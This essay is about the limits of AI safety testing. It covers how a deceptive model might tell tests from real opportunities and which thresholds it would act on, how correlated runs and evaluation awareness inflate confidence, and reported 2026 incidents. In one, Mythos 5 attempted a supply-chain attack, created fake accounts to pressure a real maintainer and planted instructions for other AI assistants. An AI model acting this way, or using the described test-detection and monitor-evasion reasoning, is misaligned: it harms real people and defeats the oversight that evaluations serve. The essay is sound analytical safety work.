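A person who wants a nerve agent recipe has to find a prompt that works, and developers can measure how long that takes. A model that acts against its developers doesn't need anyone to find such a prompt. While working, an agent comes across passwords in files, gaps in logging and messages about plans to replace it. Nobody chose these situations to make the model misbehave, but it can recognize an opportunity and act only then. Because the model itself selects when to act, developers can't limit this selection by closing accounts, and an attack success rate doesn't measure it.

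A model acting against its developers would itself search for situations where their safeguards fail, so this is one of the cases in which Shlegeris thinks people should plan for the worst. Retraining may also come too late, because the model could first corrupt its own training or copy itself elsewhere. Christiano's low-stakes argument excludes models that can do this, since a single such action could be enough to prevent retraining from fixing the problem.

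A deceptive model hides an aim of its own until it has a chance to pursue it. A reckless model has no aim beyond its assigned task but will harm other people to finish it. Theorists have written mostly about deception, while the incidents of 2026 look more like recklessness.

### Two models that pass the same test

The relevant measure is the chance that a model takes a harmful action when it has a real opportunity. A worst-case guarantee would limit that chance, but nobody can provide one for a large language model. Developers instead measure how often the model takes harmful actions in tests.

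Suppose an honest model never takes a harmful action, while a waiting model takes one whenever it classifies a situation as a real opportunity rather than a test. The waiting model correctly classifies half of all real opportunities and misclassifies one test in a billion.

| Quantity | Honest model | Waiting model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no harmful action in 100,000 tests | 100% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a harmful action given a real opportunity | 0% | 50% |
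| Harmful actions expected from 100 real opportunities | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a model behaves well during tests but will misbehave later. After 100,000 clean tests, the tester should still put that chance at 1%, because such a model would pass every test, just as a safe one would. The same result would almost rule out a model that misbehaves in one of every 1,000 situations, tests included. "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows that developers can train a model to behave well until it sees a particular cue.

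Tests reveal more if they closely resemble real opportunities. Let R be the largest factor by which anything the model could observe is likelier in a real opportunity than in a test. By the same reasoning as the earlier bound on selection,

chance of harm given a real opportunity ≤ R × chance of harm given a test.

This holds however capable the model is, because it can respond only to what it observes. If R is 100, then 30,000 independent tests without a harmful action show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm given a real opportunity is below 1%. The waiting model can exist only if R is at least 500 million, and at that value no feasible number of tests would help. If real opportunities contain something that testers can't imitate, such as a message signed with a key they don't have, R has no upper limit, and tests without a harmful action establish nothing about how the model would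 act in those opportunities.

### A million runs of one model

A company with a million employees can expect a few to steal, but not all on the same day. A million copies of a model share the same weights, so a cue that leads one copy to act against its developers will tend to have the same effect on every other copy that encounters it.

Suppose each of a million copies of a model independently has a one in a million chance of doing harm on a given day. The developer should expect about one harmful action a day, and ten or more in a day only about once in ten million days. Now suppose the copies all do harm in response to a shared cue that appears on one day in a million. The violation rate still averages one harmful action a day, but on the day the cue appears, all million copies act at once. A developer could probably cope with the first case but not the second.

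Shared weights also reduce the value of clean runs. Statisticians who work with clustered data use the formula

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two runs. With ρ = 0.01, a million runs provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. If none of them shows a violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3%, not three in a million. Further runs of the same kind hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A tester can't estimate ρ from runs that all had the same clean result, so any claim based on a large number of them includes an assumption about how alike they were.

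### Whether a deceptive model would slip

The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model would probably reveal itself in tests, because it would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Since an honest model almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, the deceptive model should have a higher rate of catastrophic behavior in tests, even if both rates are tiny. Developers would only have to notice that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, without measuring the honest model's rate precisely.

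Current models sometimes misjudge whether their surroundings are real or simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 examined a digital certificate and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the July exercise, it made the opposite mistake and treated a real person as simulated.

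A model that wanted to avoid exposure could be more careful. If it would gain as much from success as it would lose by being caught, and tests outnumber real opportunities a thousand to one, it should act only on signs at least a thousand times more likely to appear in a real opportunity than in a test. If it had more to lose, it should wait for stronger signs, and would then make fewer mistakes but also miss some real opportunities.

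The center's argument depends on two things discussed earlier: a way to estimate rates too low to observe, and a catastrophe detector that catches at least some of the catastrophic actions the model attempts without raising too many false alarms.

The test distribution must also include the situation that would trigger the model to act. In the center's example, a model picks a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day and acts only when it sees the solution. A red team can't write a test containing a solution that nobody has. To cover such cases, developers would need to know as much as the model does about the inputs it will receive, which the center hopes is possible.

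A harmful model might also go undetected without recognizing when it is being tested. If it acted harmfully at random once in a billion runs, ten million training and test runs would have only a 1% chance of exposing it, while ten billion uses after release would lead to about ten harmful actions. The rate of harmful action is the same in testing and in use, but the tests would probably miss the behavior because the model runs far more often after release.

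### How much varied tests can show

Good conduct across many kinds of test is still evidence that a model is safe. To pass them all, a model waiting for a chance to act against its developers needs a lasting aim, a reliable way to recognize tests and enough control over its written reasoning to hide what it is doing. There is no particular reason to expect a flaw that training produces by accident to appear only outside the tests.

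Anthropic makes a similar argument in its August 2026 risk report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. As Mowshowitz paraphrases it, a model would have to think about a catastrophic action so much to succeed even once that developers would catch it at least once. Anthropic's evidence includes tests in which its models were poor at reasoning that doesn't appear in their written thoughts. Mowshowitz doubts that early signs of such an action would stand out from the lesser misconduct developers already see and tolerate.

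The tests would have to cover many kinds of situation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of them, the rule of three implies that testers need about 300 kinds, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. The kinds should differ in whatever the model might respond to, such as what it could gain, whether anyone seems to be watching, how long it has worked and how often it has failed. Changing only the names and file formats in one scenario adds little.

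Testers can also start a model partway through misconduct. In UK AISI's sabotage continuation test, they give the model a record of earlier reasoning and actions that begin an attempt to sabotage safety research, then observe what it does next. This can reveal conduct that a model would rarely start unprompted, but it doesn't measure how often the model would start it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in tests of coding assistants at a simulated AI laboratory. That is good evidence about average conduct on such work, but weaker evidence about what a model would do with a rare opportunity.

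Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested before Mythos 5, shows how much a broad set of tests can miss. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of that model's system card, a team spent 24 hours running about 12 kinds of assessment before staff could use the model in agentic tools, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. Varied use exposed what the tests had missed, which supports the case for variety, but staff were already using the model by then.

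### The July 2026 incident

In AISI's security exercise, which ran from July 25 to 28, 2026, each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic normally adds for general release were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI did 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

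In the most serious run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted a malicious change to a real project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the change, and hid instructions to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

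Mythos 5's rate of 21% is far above the rates in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so the rate was one in 120 million. Three of the four cases came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cyber evaluation, a rate of one in 47,000.

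The figures cover different models and don't count exactly the same things, so they can't establish whether Claude got worse, but they do show how much a rate depends on opportunity. A model can't break into a real system from a run with no connection to one, and nearly all of the 481 million transcripts probably came from such runs. The average over all of them is accurate but almost useless for predicting what a model will do when it can reach a real system.

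### What the replays found

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation to find out what would have stopped it. Another program supplied realistic responses to the model's commands. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that falsely described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real.

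Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

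Other models behaved similarly. Across ten models with 225 runs each, 42% of runs continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between words and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

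A developer who measured these models' average conduct by asking them questions would have got reassuring answers. But the replays cover one rare situation and start after the model has already decided to attack, so they can't show how often it would make that decision.

For a broader test, the researchers used an automated process to write 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a specific target it was allowed to attack. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

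| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
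| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. The rate might be higher for a more capable model with the same inclinations, or with an easier target. These explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be faithful, and many runs included a mixture of reasons.

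Opus 5.5's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If its 300 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 1%. But it faced each of the 100 scenarios three times. If it always makes the same choice in a given scenario, the runs count as only 100 and the limit is 3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like these, which researchers modeled on a failure they already knew about. For the same reason, Mythos 5's 60% rate in these scenarios does not estimate how often it attacks strangers in ordinary work.

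Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its overall alignment assessment. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may be due to Opus 4.8 running out of space in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, a broad average had not revealed a large difference in how the models behaved on one kind of task. Mythos 5 did show this behavior in simulation once someone had built the right one, which is encouraging for those who rely on testing.

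Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning during the incident, accepting whatever conclusion let it continue the task. This doesn't look like the behavior of a deceptive model waiting for a chance to act. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers use Claude. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every clearly invalid argument of this kind that the researchers found favored continuing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, had already blamed the earlier incidents on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with poor operational security.

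### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described their alignment risk as "very low", after Anthropic (2026) corrected an executive summary that had called it "low". By August, the official rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

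According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The change doesn't reflect a measured failure rate. The report covered events only up to July 15. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident when it published the report.

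Anthropic distinguishes between a model's average and rare behavior. It calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and so should show up in training or evaluation, and context-dependent if it occurs under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive very unlikely. With less confidence, it rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low.

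Mowshowitz objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not being trained or tested. This is a serious problem for the distinction, because such a model would pass every evaluation it recognized, and the supposedly narrow context would cover most of its work after release. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic did not notice three real intrusions among about 141,000 runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

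The incidents weaken the argument that developers would catch a dangerous model at least once. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own cases, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. A model that convinces itself its actions are acceptable can do harm without writing down a plan to do so.

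A model that behaves better on average can also pose more risk. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but also said it was much more capable, used more autonomously and better at working around restrictions. If a new model misbehaves half as often per opportunity but has ten times as many opportunities, the expected number of harmful actions rises fivefold.

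### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes all these rates harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, in 2025 Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model but also found it far better than earlier models at recognizing tests. Mythos Preview appeared to show more of this awareness than Claude Opus 4.6.

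Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that distort test results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test may overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its alignment, it may behave unusually well, and the test may understate the danger. In 89% of runs in the broad test, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. A model may therefore be able to work out more than its written reasoning shows.

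Models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed the belief that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal work. If models take more liberties when they think no real people are involved, this mistake is itself dangerous.

Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's scenarios and also recognized the alignment test much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. A simple calculation shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, which happens in a share s of runs. Then

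measured rate = (1 − s) × rate when it doesn't recognize the test.

If the rate without recognition stays at 20% while s rises from 50% to 95%, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%. The model looks ten times safer, although it behaves the same as before when it doesn't suspect a test.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, raises the same question. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The workplace results measure average conduct, and the signs of greater awareness make them a less reliable guide to conduct outside tests. The evasion results raise a problem of selection,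 because a model that can choose what a monitor sees can also choose which of its actions are recorded.

### When people or training select for misconduct

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations across models from six developers to look for substantial misalignment in agents. A deliberate search like this shows what models can do under chosen conditions, but not how often they do it. Anthropic also cites a case from outside the laboratory. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal. This case shows that such behavior can occur in real use, but a single case doesn't indicate a rate.

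Training can also select for behavior that looks good to whatever assigns the score. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often.

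When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by creating a conflict between grader and developers that ordinary tests don't contain. The tendency to follow the grader grew as training continued to reward high scores, so their result is evidence about how models behave when training selects for those scores. It doesn't show how often a released model would cause harm, because the model versions they tested had no safety training and the researchers had supplied the conflicting beliefs.

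A model of this kind can be unsafe without having a hidden plan. It might do well on every test because it expects to be graded, then behave differently on a task it expects nobody to check. More graded tests would mostly confirm that it does well when it expects a grade. Developers would learn more from tasks that give the model good reason to believe it won't be graded, provided it doesn't recognize those as tests too.
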